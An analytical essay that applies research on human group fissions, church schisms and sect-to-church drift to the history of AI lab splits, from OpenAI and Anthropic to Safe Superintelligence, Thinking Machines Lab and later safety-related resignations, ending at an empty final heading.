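*Causes, Consequences, and Kin Bias of Human Group Fissions* (Walker and Hill, 2014) reviews ethnographic accounts of communities that split. Most split because of internal political conflict, and scarce resources were the second most common cause. Relatives tended to leave together, as they do in other social animals, so members of each new community were more closely related to each other than members of the old one had been. That makes it easier for natural selection to favour costly behaviour such as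 fighting for the group or keeping the peace within it, as in Hamilton's account of altruism.

Splits can also make neighbouring villages genetically different. Smouse, Vitzthum and Neel (1981), in *The Impact of Random and Lineal Fission on the Genetic Divergence of Small Human Groups*, studied the Yanomama of the Amazon. They attribute some of the difference to chance, and suggest that who left with whom better explains some of the rest.

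To measure how strongly relatives sort themselves, we need to compare a split with what would happen without any sorting. This baseline should assign whole households to sides at random, rather than individuals, because families and households move together. Moving together makes small communities more closely related than large ones even if the households choose sides at random.

Walker and Hill therefore built an index that starts from households. It is near zero when the members of each new community are about as closely related to one another as if households had grouped at random, and near one when they are as closely related as possible, as when a lineage divides exactly into its branches. Two splits of Ache villages in Paraguay had low scores that did not differ significantly from zero. A split among the Piaroa of Venezuela scored close to one. These cases show that splits can vary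 widely, but they are too few to show what is typical.

In a lab, the equivalent of a household is a team. In the invented lab of 100 people, 12 left and 9 of them were safety-minded, which would happen about once in 73,000 tries if individuals left at random. But a respected manager may take her whole team with her. Suppose the lab has 25 teams of four, and 18 of its 20 safety-minded people sit in six of those teams, three to a team. If three whole teams leave at random, 9 of the 12 people who leave will be safety-minded about once in 115 tries. Now suppose instead that the lab has eight departments, and one department of 12 contains 9 of the safety-minded people. If one department leaves at random, the chance that it is this one is one in eight.

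A version of the index for labs could use the share of variance in views that lies between the two labs. When random teams leave, that share averages 2.6%. If all 12 leavers were safety-minded, it would be 55%. The invented split has a share of 26%, so it would score about 0.45.

If the people who left all worked for the same manager, a lopsided departure is weak evidence that they chose each other for their views. The evidence would be much stronger if teams had divided, with the worried members leaving and the others staying. The new lab is 75% safety-minded in either case, but people who followed a manager out of loyalty may follow her again if she changes her mind about risk.

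### How a quarrel becomes a split

Dyck and Starke (1999), in *The formation of breakaway organizations*, interviewed people at 11 church organisations where a group had left to start a new one. They divided the process into six stages, with five events that moved people from one stage to the next.

| Stage | What led to the next stage |
|---|---|
| Relative harmony | Someone introduced conflicting ideas |
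| Idea development | The ideas gained legitimacy |
| Change | Members took alarm |
| Resistance | Views polarised |
| Intense conflict | People found a justification for leaving |
| Exit | |

Open conflict comes late in this sequence. At an AI lab, a product manager might propose selling access to a model before the safety team has finished testing it. The chief executive backs the idea, and the lab starts launching models sooner. Then a safety researcher finds that someone skipped a test, and her colleagues have to take sides. By then the new practice has a budget and customers, so reversing it would be much harder than rejecting the original proposal would have been.

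Dyck and Starke also studied three organisations where the group stayed. In these, an event that brought people together took the place of the one that polarised them, and the process ended in what they call "dissonant harmony". Three cases are too few to show which events hold a group together. The interview evidence is also weakened because people who know how a quarrel ended may remember its earlier stages in a way that fits the ending.

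An uneasy peace like this can help the parent a lot, because the dissenters keep the influence they would lose by leaving. But this is true only if the harmonising event changes a decision as well as calming people down.

The quarrel is often about who gets to decide. *Upheavals in Congregations* (1996) examined 11 self-governing congregations that had each lost a breakaway group, and found that governance and doctrine were the main reasons for the splits. The two are hard to separate, since a doctrinal dispute soon raises the question of who may settle it.

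### Which churches split

Sutton and Chaves (2004), in *Explaining Schism in American Protestant Denominations, 1890–1990*, followed 178 Baptist, Lutheran, Methodist, and Presbyterian and Reformed denominations (national organisations of local congregations). Each had at least 1,000 members at some point. The denominations had 68 schisms over the century, and a typical one had a little under a 1% chance of splitting in any year.

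Sutton and Chaves argue that disagreement alone rarely splits a church. Schisms tend to come when leaders try to centralise power or enforce a single policy. American Methodists had disagreed about slavery since they organised in 1784. A compromise of 1816 barred slaveholders from church office only where state law let them free their slaves. In 1844 the General Conference tried to remove a southern bishop who had become a slaveholder by inheritance and marriage in Georgia, where the law forbade freeing slaves. He had not broken the 1816 rule. The southern Methodists then left to form their own church. Abolitionists pressed many other American churches before the Civil War, but only some split.

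The statistics fit this argument in part. One year after its founding or a merger, a denomination was about five times as likely to split as it was one year after a schism. For a denomination with 100,000 members and no ties to a liberal federation, their formula gives these yearly chances:

| | After a founding or merger | After a schism |
|---|---|---|
| One year later | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Ten years later | 0.5% | 0.4% |

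Mergers and foundings impose new authority on congregations, while a schism separates people who disagree and leaves both sides more uniform. The difference disappears within about 20 years. Sutton and Chaves suggest that the adults who live through these events do not pass on their resentment, or the caution that follows a split, to their successors.

However, changes in the denominations' agencies, such as adding offices or moving them into one city, had no detectable effect on splits, although historians describe many fights over these changes. Sutton and Chaves think their data on agencies may have been too imprecise to show an effect. They expected denominations that controlled their clergy more tightly to split less, but found no difference.

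A denomination with ten times as many members was about 2.7 times as likely to split in a given year, perhaps because larger churches contain more varied people or are harder to control. Denominations in the main liberal federation, the Federal Council of Churches and its successor, were about 70% less likely to split. Membership in the conservative federations made no difference, so Sutton and Chaves attribute the lower rate to liberal churches' tolerance of disagreement. An earlier study by Liebman, Sutton and Wuthnow (1988) had also linked size to more schisms and the liberal federation to fewer, but Sutton and Chaves consider the federation finding suspect because the study counted any denomination that ever joined a federation as a member throughout its history.

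All 68 breakaway churches stayed in the same religious family as their parents, such as Methodist or Baptist, while changing the point in dispute. Similarly, labs founded over safety have gone on training large models.

If a split makes further splits less likely in labs, as it does in churches, both the parent and the new lab should be less likely to split again for some time. OpenAI does not fit this pattern, since Safe Superintelligence was founded only three years after Anthropic. One lab proves little, but rapid hiring would explain why the effect fades faster in a company. A church takes about 20 years to replace the adults who remember a schism, whereas a lab that grows tenfold in three years is staffed mostly by people who joined after the first split.

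Money is also likely to matter more for labs than for churches. Wars, immigration, business failures and the overall level of church membership did not affect the rate of schism. Sutton and Chaves had partly predicted this, because a schism reallocates existing congregations. Those congregations bring their members and donations with them, but researchers who leave a lab can't bring its computing power, so they depend on outside conditions in a way that congregations don't.

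### How a sect becomes a church

Sociologists of religion have a theory about how breakaway groups change after they leave. A sect is in high tension with its surroundings, meaning that it rejects much of what the wider society accepts, while a church is at ease with that society. H. Richard Niebuhr argued in 1929 that successful sects turn into churches, and Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge later developed his argument in terms of tension. Hinings and Raynard (2014) point out in *Religion and organization theory* that much of this theory is about changes in an organisation's form, which makes it easier to apply outside religion.

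A lab that refuses to release certain models is in tension with customers and investors who want them released. The tension falls if the lab gives in, which would count as drift. It can also fall without drift, if customers and governments come to share the lab's worries.

The usual explanation for why sects turn into churches is that their members get richer. *Social Mobility and Sect Transformation* (Everton, 2005) describes the steps. Sects recruit mostly from people with little money or status. Their children do better and have more to lose from radical beliefs, so they press the group to relax. A more relaxed group attracts wealthier recruits, who press for more relaxation. Eventually the group becomes a church, and people who miss the old strictness found a new sect.

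Older accounts credited the children's success to the diligence and thrift that sects teach. Stark and Bainbridge added a statistical reason, which is that if sects recruit people who are unusually badly off, the children will tend to be closer to the population average even if the sect teaches them nothing useful. Everton tested this on 3,229 white American men who had stayed in the religious tradition they grew up in. This table, calculated from his counts, shows the share in the highest of five occupational groups.

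| Tradition | Fathers | Sons | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Protestant | 20.8% | 33.1% | +12.2 points |
| Mainline Protestant | 36.9% | 46.5% | +9.6 points |
| Roman Catholic | 32.2% | 39.1% | +6.9 points |
| Jewish, other or none | 44.5% | 48.2% | +3.7 points |

Conservative Protestants, the group closest to the sect end of the scale, rose the most. In Everton's full model they were nearly eight times as likely as others to move from the lowest group, farming, to the highest. The raw gap is much smaller, with 27.5% of conservative Protestant farmers' sons making that move, compared with 22.6% of mainline Protestant farmers' sons. Everton tested only the first half of the theory and did not check whether the sons who rose furthest were the ones who wanted looser rules.

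In *Moving from Sect to Church*, Stockard, Stanley and Johnson (2001) surveyed the beliefs of 146 Oregon ministers from three denominations in the Holiness tradition, which grew largely out of Methodism. The tradition's founding doctrine is sanctification, a second work of grace that cleanses a person's sinful nature after conversion. The survey combined five questions about it into a scale from 5, the most traditional, to 20. The average was 8, so most ministers were still fairly traditional.

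A minister 30 years younger than another scored about 1.2 points less traditionally. A minister who drew 500 people on Sundays also scored about 1.2 points less traditionally than one who drew 100. Ministers whose parents had been ministers scored 0.7 points less traditionally, although that result is borderline. All of this fits the theory, but a single survey can't show change over time. Older ministers may have grown more traditional with age, and ministers who want a large congregation may play down an unusual doctrine to get one.

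About three quarters of the ministers thought it very important for their churches to emphasise sanctification, yet fewer than a third had preached on it many times in the past year. People can keep endorsing a founding doctrine long after they have stopped putting much work into it. The same gap would probably exist between what a lab's staff or website says about safety and how much work the lab does on it.

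Professional leadership is another suspected cause. *The Condemnation by Incumbents*, a page on the religious website TruthUnity, describes an argument that educated, well-paid clergy soften the message to make their congregations grow, which drives away the most committed members and lowers average commitment. Stockard and colleagues found no separate effect of education on ministers' belief in sanctification, but nearly all the ministers they studied had finished college, so this is a weak test. The parallel at a lab would be an experienced executive whose earlier employers rewarded growth.

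Something much like regression to the average happens in labs, since ordinary hiring dilutes the founders' unusually strong views. Wealth may also change labs, and sooner than it changes sects, because an employee with shares in a fast-growing lab can become rich within a few years, while a sect member may wait a generation for prosperity. That employee can also stand to lose a great deal if the lab delays a product.

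### Why strictness can help a group compete

In the early 1970s Dean Kelley argued that strict churches were doing better than lenient ones. If he was right, relaxing the rules can harm a church even if it attracts some people. *Why Evangelical Churches Thrive* (2011) explains that he meant strictness, not conservative belief. A liberal church could also be strict, although most were not. *Why the Upstarts Win Again* quotes his related claims that a strong organisation will lose its strength if it loses its strictness, and that strictness tends to decay.

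In 1994, the economist Laurence Iannaccone offered an explanation for why people join churches that forbid ordinary pleasures. He argued that members together produce much of what a church offers, such as warm services and help in a crisis, and that some people enjoy these things without contributing. The church can't easily identify them, but it can require everyone to make a visible sacrifice, such as wearing unusual clothes or giving up alcohol. This puts off people who would contribute little.

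A wasteful rule can leave the members who stay better off. In an invented example, the committed half of a group always does its share of the work, which lowers each worker's benefit by 2, and the uncommitted half does none. If everyone worked, membership would be worth 12 to a committed person and 4 to an uncommitted one, before subtracting the burden of the work. Both values fall in proportion as fewer people work, so with half the group working, a committed member gets 6 − 2 = 4 and an uncommitted one gets 2. The group then adopts a rule that produces nothing and reduces each member's benefit by 5. The uncommitted members leave, because membership is never worth more than 4 to them. The committed members now get 12 − 2 − 5 = 5, up from 4.

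If the rule's burden were more than 10, the committed members would leave too. *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (2014), a blog post on Iannaccone's argument, also points out that strictness has limits, and adds that churches can be strict about the wrong things. Strict and lenient groups can also coexist by serving different people. McBride (2005) models competition between denominations with different degrees of tension, and notes an argument that competition can push them towards different segments of the market.

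To help an AI lab in the same way, strictness would have to impose a burden that careless people mind more than careful ones do. A long safety review that the reviewer's colleagues can see might be such a burden, and so might pay somewhat below what rivals offer. A published policy that requires nothing of individual employees would not screen anyone out. A lab that pays as much as its rivals or more may attract excellent engineers, but it can't use low pay to screen out careless people.

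The analogy is weakest on who benefits from what the group produces. Church members enjoy the results of each other's commitment, while much of the benefit of a lab's caution goes to the public. Strictness may help a lab attract better staff, but that gives it no reason to accept a costly delay when it decides whether to launch.

### Sects that stay strict and churches that become strict again

Not every sect relaxes. The 2014 blog post cites the Mormon Church as an example of a good balance between strictness and leniency. Jehovah's Witnesses have also kept demanding rules while growing in many countries. Among the ministers Stockard and colleagues surveyed, denomination predicted belief better than age, church size or family background did. With other factors held constant, Church of God ministers scored 2.5 points less traditional than Church of the Nazarene ministers, and Evangelical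 Church ministers scored 1.4 points less traditional.

The Nazarenes have a formal creed and the Church of God has none, which suggests that writing a doctrine down helps preserve it, although the Evangelical Church also has a creed and its ministers were less traditional on sanctification than the Nazarenes. The Evangelical Church also had the most recent founding dispute of the three. It formed in 1968, when congregations refused to join a merger with the Methodists that they considered too liberal, whereas the Nazarenes' church dates from the early twentieth century. The survey therefore does not support the idea that a recent split over principle keeps a group closest to its founding doctrine, though it covered only three denominations in one state.

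Churches may also move back towards strictness. Finke and Stark (2001), in *The new holy clubs*, note that Niebuhr assumed the change runs only one way. They set out a newer theory, in which religious groups that depend on a market can shift towards higher tension under certain conditions, and test parts of it on Methodist congregations. The argument about clergy implies that a group that suppresses its stricter members loses them, and with them the chance of an internal revival. A lab's return to strictness would likewise depend on people who want it, so a lab whose safety staff had left in protest would have to hire reformers from outside.

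### Signs of drift in a lab

The theory suggests six things that outsiders could look for in a safety-founded lab.

| Sign | What to count | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Later generations | Share of staff and senior managers who joined after the founding | The lab may have selected newcomers for their views |
| A stake in the status quo | Outside money as a share of spending, and staff wealth held in the lab's shares | Founders may keep control however much they raise |
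| Professional leaders | Top executives hired from companies with no safety mission | Some may bring stricter procedures with them |
| Relaxed rules | Commitments weakened and strengthened, and whether changes came just before a rule would have applied | A lab may drop a rule because it did no good |
| Doctrine without practice | Computing power, staff time and launch delays devoted to safety, compared with public statements | A lab that has had no dangerous launch has had none to delay |
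| New dissenters | Staff who leave over safety, especially groups that found a stricter lab | Departures also rise when money is easy to raise, and contracts may silence people |

The first three measure pressure to drift, while the others come closer to measuring drift itself. A lab could hire thousands of people and take billions in outside money and still keep its rules. Public information about Anthropic covers its growth, funding and written rules much better than its practice.

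New dissenters are the most distinctive sign, because the theory predicts that the process will repeat. TruthUnity's *The Viral Ministry* quotes Finke and Stark on an "endless cycle of sect formation, transformation, schism, and rebirth". If a group left Anthropic over safety and founded a stricter lab, the cycle would have begun again. If no such group appeared, that would be harder to interpret, since dissenters may have stayed or failed to raise the money.

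The order of events is a further test. In the standard account, the membership changes first, then the rules loosen, and then dissenters leave. If a lab relaxed its rules while most of its staff were still early hires, the cause is more likely to be pressure from rivals or investors, or the founders changing their minds. Comparing the lab with its parent and with rivals that grew as fast would also help. If all of them relaxed similar rules in the same year, something outside the labs is probably a better explanation than the ageing of a sect.

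## Case histories of AI lab splits

Sociologists expect a breakaway group to become less strict as it grows, until new dissenters leave and start their own. AI labs have split only a handful of times, but that is enough to look for this cycle. People who left a larger lab helped found each of the labs below. Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence were clearly founded over safety concerns, OpenAI only loosely so, and the other two not at all.

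| Offspring | Parent | Founded | Group that left | Stated reason | Safety-founded? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Google, in part | 2015 | Mainly Ilya Sutskever | Advanced AI that benefits everyone and that Google does not control | Loosely | Leading lab, close rival of Anthropic |
| Anthropic | OpenAI | 2021 | About 13 | A company devoted entirely to scaling plus safety | Yes | On the stock market at about $1.5 trillion, with about 5,300 staff |
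| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI | 2024 | 2, joined by one outsider | Safe superintelligence as the only product | Yes | $8 billion raised, no product by July |
| Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI | 2025 | At least 4 | AI that extends human will and judgement | No | One tool for developers; several founders gone to OpenAI and Meta |
| Mirendil | Anthropic | 2026 | 2 | AI for scientific research | No | In talks over $175 million early in the year |

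OpenAI's founders, who included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Greg Brockman, feared that Google would end up controlling the most powerful AI, so they set up a non-profit in December 2015. Hetzner (2024), in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*, recalls their promise to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of the organisation's own interest. OpenAI was hardly a split in the strict sense, because no faction of Google staff left together. Sutskever came from Google to be research director, but Brockman came from the payments company Stripe. The founders' motive, though, was close to the one Anthropic's founders gave when they left OpenAI about five years later.

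### Why Anthropic's founders left

Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president, gave their own account of the split in a 2022 video. *Anthropic AI*, Matuschak's page of notes on the company, transcribes part of it. Dario said the group had been making a focused bet on "scaling plus safety" inside a larger organisation, but came to think it would be better to have an organisation where every strategic decision followed from that bet. (Scaling means training ever larger models.) When Anthropic announced $124 million in funding in May 2021, it likewise promised AI systems that would be more capable as well as more reliable.

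The founders' words suggest they did not think OpenAI's models were getting too powerful, and Dario Amodei had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 himself. They claimed to be taking with them a way of combining the development of powerful models with safety. A lab can train some of the world's most capable models without abandoning that approach, as long as safety still governs its decisions.

The Financial Times reported in 2021, citing two people familiar with the split, that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after disagreements over its direction following Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) gives the better-known account, that the founders worried OpenAI under Altman was not on a path to develop AI safely.

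A Wall Street Journal account, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished in 2026, is mostly about power, credit and personal conflict, though the earliest disputes it describes were about policy. In 2016, before he joined OpenAI, Dario argued with Brockman over whether AI developers should tell the public what they expected or go to the government first. The next year, Brockman raised the idea of selling artificial general intelligence to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Dario thought this was close to treason and considered quitting, but the lab discussed the idea only briefly.

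Later quarrels were about who had authority over what. After Musk left in early 2018, Dario agreed to stay on condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, then learned that Altman had told those two they could fire him. The Amodeis kept Brockman off the language-model project. Dario thought Altman underplayed his contribution, and he was angry when he found out by accident that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. In early 2020 Altman accused the siblings of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, which they denied. Soon afterwards the executives' written reviews of one another started another fight. When Altman asked Dario to stay at the end of that year, Dario said he would have to report directly to the board and couldn't work with Brockman.

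The Journal's reporters interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders. Many of these sources probably had a financial stake in how the public saw the companies, which were about to sell shares, and they were describing events up to ten years old. The founders had as much reason to prefer a story about principle.

The accounts are easier to reconcile than they look. In Klepper and Thompson's model, losing influence can be enough to make a manager leave. Someone who believes that a lab is taking the wrong approach to risk will want more control over it, so a fight over reporting lines doesn't show that safety was a pretext. Churches, similarly, often split over who gets to decide a question of doctrine. During his last weeks at OpenAI, Dario wrote a memo dividing AI companies into "market" companies, which help people by selling products, and "public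 good" companies, which do safety research and address the dangers of AI. He wrote that the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. This is unusually close to Klepper and Thompson's model, in which managers disagree about a single number.

But the memo came after the group had decided to leave, so it doesn't show that he had argued for that mix inside OpenAI and lost. He also won the clearest policy fight in the Journal's account, which was over selling to governments. The Microsoft investment is the most likely example of a strategic decision that went against the leavers, but the evidence for that comes from two unnamed sources.

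Leaving had probably become easier by the time of the split. GPT-3 came out in 2020, and the people who had built it could expect investors to listen. Safety concerns and personal grievances don't explain the timing very well, because both went back to at least 2017.

### How assortative the split was

Although this split was over safety, an OpenAI researcher later wrote that of the seven people on OpenAI's main alignment team at the end of 2020, four were still at OpenAI and none worked at Anthropic. The team, then called Reflection, tried to make models do what people intend.

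None of the safety team's seven members joined Anthropic, but this is less damaging than it sounds. If OpenAI had 150 staff and 13 left at random, there would be about a 50% chance that none of them came from a given team of seven. The observation does rule out the simplest account, in which the safety team left together. If each member had independently had an even chance of joining Anthropic, the probability that none did would be 1 in 128.

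Other people who followed the split replied that many safety-minded staff at OpenAI had worked in engineering or policy and never belonged to the alignment team. One of those who replied listed 13 people who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, which matches the Journal's figure of the two Amodeis and nearly a dozen others. The list relies partly on LinkedIn profiles, and one of the 13 had been a consultant, so the counts below are approximate.

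| Who counts as a safety person | Number of the 13 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the alignment team | 0 | 0% |
| People who did or oversaw technical safety work, including interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 4 | 31% |
| The same, plus policy staff | 7 | 54% |
| The same, plus people with earlier or part-time safety roles | 9 | 69% |

How surprising these shares are depends on what share of OpenAI's staff met the same definition, which isn't public. If a fifth did, a random group of 13 would include four or more about a quarter of the time and seven or more about once in 140 tries. If 30% did, it would include seven or more about once in 16 tries. A broader definition would cover more of OpenAI's staff, so the broad counts are less surprising than they seem.

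Another possible explanation is that people left because of their ties to Dario Amodei. He was in charge of research, and several of those who left had worked for him on GPT-3 or on how models improve with size. His circle at OpenAI called themselves "the pandas", according to the Journal's account, and at least some of them left together. But the policy and safety staff split, with some leaving with him and others staying, which is better evidence that people chose according to their views.

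Like-minded people probably left together, but this was mostly true of those who wanted to build large models carefully. Alignment researchers divided differently, with some staying at OpenAI while Paul Christiano, who led their team, left to set up a non-profit.

### OpenAI's safety staff after each departure

A parent lab that loses much of its safety-minded staff in a split can hire replacements, as OpenAI did. After 2020 it hired Jan Leike to lead alignment research, along with others who had long worried about advanced AI. In 2023 it set up a Superalignment team under Leike and Sutskever to work out how to control systems more capable than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

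The second round of losses was harder on the safety staff. In November 2023 Sutskever joined three other board members in removing Altman, but within days he asked for Altman back. Sutskever left in May 2024, and Leike resigned at about the same time. Hetzner reports that Leike accused OpenAI of breaking its promise about the 20%. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team that month and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Later that year, as Miles Brundage left, OpenAI also broke up the team he led, which advised on how ready the company and the world were for very capable AI.

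Leike joined Anthropic rather than founding a lab, and according to American Bazaar he now leads safety research there. OpenAI had hired him to replace people it lost in the first split, then lost him to the lab those people had founded. Once a lab founded over safety exists, later dissenters at the parent lab can move there without raising any money, so the first split makes further departures easier and founding more labs less necessary.

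People also move from Anthropic to OpenAI. According to VKTR, Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher at Anthropic, did so in early 2026. Such moves are too few to restore what OpenAI lost, but each one brings some of Anthropic's methods to OpenAI.

Researchers have also continued to resign from OpenAI in protest over issues other than catastrophic risk. American Bazaar reports that Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, left in 2025 saying that the company had grown reluctant to publish research critical of AI use. Zoë Hitzig resigned in February 2026 over OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. In an essay quoted by Global News, she wrote that the company seemed to have "stopped asking the questions I'd joined to help answer".

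### Safe Superintelligence

A month after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple. In their founding statement, they described safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as the company's mission, name and entire product plan. They promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" and a business model that would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure.

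Safe Superintelligence counts as safety-founded because of that statement, not because of anything Sutskever said about OpenAI. In his farewell he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was both safe and beneficial. The criticism came from his former teacher, Geoffrey Hinton, who told Bloomberg that people like Sutskever had wanted significant resources for safety and people like Altman hadn't. Safe Superintelligence also didn't continue the quarrel that produced Anthropic. In 2018 Sutskever had been one of the two people Dario Amodei didn't want in charge. The two labs came out of different factions, which makes it harder to treat concern for safety at OpenAI as a single position that both inherited.

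Investors gave the new lab $1 billion within four months and later valued it at $32 billion, according to *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026). In 2025 Meta hired away Gross, the only founder who hadn't come from OpenAI.

The lab's stated goal has not changed. In October 2026 its website still listed a safe superintelligence as its one product. Its plan for getting there has shifted somewhat. Sutskever had said that the lab might release nothing until it found a fundamentally better way to make powerful AI safe and controllable. By January 2026, some listeners had taken his remarks on a podcast as a hint that a release was coming, according to *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026).

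In July the chip maker Nvidia invested $5 billion in SSI, bringing the total to $8 billion. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) says the lab expected to have ten times as much computing power within 12 months and still had no product. Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026) reports Sutskever's explanation that the lab now had research worth scaling up.

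None of this breaks a founding promise. But the other labs are scaling up too, and Nvidia, which gained access to this lab's research, also sells chips to nearly all of the lab's rivals. The lab has no customers, and it has stayed away from product cycles partly by becoming more dependent on investors. Because it has launched nothing, it has had no risky launch to delay, and outsiders have very little evidence for judging its safety practice.

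### Founders who went back

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, but not over safety. Several of her first colleagues there had also worked at OpenAI. The lab raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of about $12 billion. Its first product, Tinker, helps researchers adapt existing models.

Andrew Tulloch, a cofounder of Thinking Machines Lab, left for Meta in late 2025. In one week of January 2026, OpenAI rehired two more cofounders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, and Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team. At least two other researchers were also leaving, one of them for OpenAI. The companies gave conflicting accounts of Zoph's exit. Kahn and Goldman list several reasons why young labs struggle to keep people. Established companies pay more in cash, offer shares that staff can sell sooner, and have more chips. Some employees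 also missed the pace of regular product launches. A former OpenAI researcher told them that the departures had more to do with money than anything else, and that OpenAI may have wanted to spoil the new lab's fundraising.

Thinking Machines lost three people to its parent in a week. In the biological comparison, the parent has partly reabsorbed its offspring. The same loss could have a large effect on a safety-founded lab. In the invented split described earlier, swapping three founders for three of the parent's other staff removed most of the variance between the two labs. Thinking Machines had no distinctive concern for safety, but a rich parent could make the same offers to the staff of a lab that did.

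All seven of Anthropic's founders still hold senior jobs at the company, including chief executive, president, chief science officer and head of interpretability research. They appear in a photograph of the Nasdaq ceremony on 19 November, published with Associated Press' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The Week's *Anthropic* gives the company's headcount as about 5,300, so the group of about 13 that left OpenAI would now make up roughly a quarter of one percent of the staff. If founding traits survive at Anthropic through its founders, it is because of the authority they hold.

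It is hard to say why the seven stayed. They may have chosen each other well in 2020. Unlike Murati's colleagues, they also had a product that sold and shares that kept rising. Because staying paid as well as leaving, their staying is weak evidence of conviction.

### Labs founded by people who left Anthropic

Anthropic's former staff have now started labs of their own, which allows a first look at the stricter, third-generation test of reproduction.

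Behnam Neyshabur, who led a scientific reasoning team at Anthropic, and Harsh Mehta, a senior researcher there, left in December 2025 and founded Mirendil. The company aims to use AI to speed up research in fields such as biology and materials science. The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research* reports that the founders were negotiating to raise $175 million at a valuation of $1 billion. The rest of the founding team included a former xAI employee and a former OpenAI intern. Humans&, another new lab, also has a founder from Anthropic, but its other founders came from xAI, Google and elsewhere, and it aims to build AI that helps people work together.

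Safety made Anthropic distinctive, but so far neither lab founded by its former staff has given safety as a main reason for existing. Similarly, Fairchild Semiconductor's spin-offs inherited its techniques but not its founders' grievances. The founders of the two labs may still have picked up careful habits at Anthropic that outsiders can't see, and both labs are too new to have faced a dangerous launch.

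These labs are part of a much larger group. Singh cites a count by The Economist of 29 "neolabs", research labs started by well-known AI researchers, that had been founded over two years and had raised $23 billion in total. Fewer than 35% (at most ten) had released anything commercial, and slightly more than half had published code. The neolabs raised an average of about $800 million each, but the money is very unevenly spread. Safe Superintelligence's $8 billion and Thinking Machines' $2 billion would make up more than two fifths of the total if the count includes both in full. Anthropic's share sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), about three and a half times as much as all 29 neolabs combined.

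Founding a lab has become fairly common, and money for famous researchers isn't scarce. That weakens the argument that so few new labs are founded over safety because dissenters can't raise the funds.

### Resignations from Anthropic

Anthropic largely escaped public resignations until 2026. Fortune (2026) observes that most earlier ones had been aimed at OpenAI.

In February Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards against misuse, published a resignation letter saying that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns* quotes him as saying he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it is to let values govern actions. He made no specific accusation against the company and said he had achieved what he wanted there. He planned to write, perhaps study poetry, and work as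 a facilitator and community builder.

Jacob Coxon was much more accusatory when he resigned in September. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In posts reproduced by Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. He called for labs to coordinate, possibly including a temporary ban on making models more capable.

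Jacob Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence that Anthropic had drifted than the publicity suggests. He had been there for only four months, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, and he said he had not personally seen it compromise on safety to stay ahead. He was worried about where competition was taking the industry. By leaving, he gave up shares that would have vested two months later, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that he joined partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, so he is also an example of a lab attracting like-minded recruits.

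In an unusual response from inside the company, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon that staff really do believe AI could kill everyone. This is decent evidence that one version of the founding trait, the attitude of the staff, has lasted through a great deal of hiring, at least among researchers. It is much weaker evidence about practice, because the same people kept building the models.

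Shaya Zarkesh offers a theory of how the attitude and the practice can come apart. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and left in about August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off for Anthropic's existence. In November Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, set out his argument, which runs roughly like this:

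1. Anthropic hires people who care about doing good, and they believe it is more likely than its rivals to handle AI well.
2. If so, keeping Anthropic ahead is itself a good deed, and compromises on safety become easier to justify when they protect its lead.
3. The case for pushing ahead depends on rivals being untrustworthy, so the company has a reason to go on thinking badly of them.
4. That distrust then makes it harder for labs to agree on slowing down together.

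On this view, concern for safety persists and drives the race. The founders' low opinion of OpenAI may be the trait Anthropic has kept most faithfully. The Journal's account of the split gives this some support. It describes Amodei comparing OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies, and an internal brand strategy that presents Anthropic as the "healthy alternative". At Fairchild, the founders' quarrel did not last beyond the next round of departures, but Anthropic and OpenAI were still competing directly, and their quarrel remained useful.

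Zarkesh credits Anthropic, his former employer, with real sacrifices, such as admitting outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run, and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. These sacrifices, and several labs' public statements in favour of slowing down, are hard to reconcile with the claim that distrust of rivals always wins. His account of the early years, which he did not witness, is weaker. He writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, but its 2021 announcement already promised more capable systems. He also reports that during his own time there, any decision that risked falling behind had to meet a very high bar. This testimony is more valuable, though it comes from only one person.

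### Dissenters who found no lab

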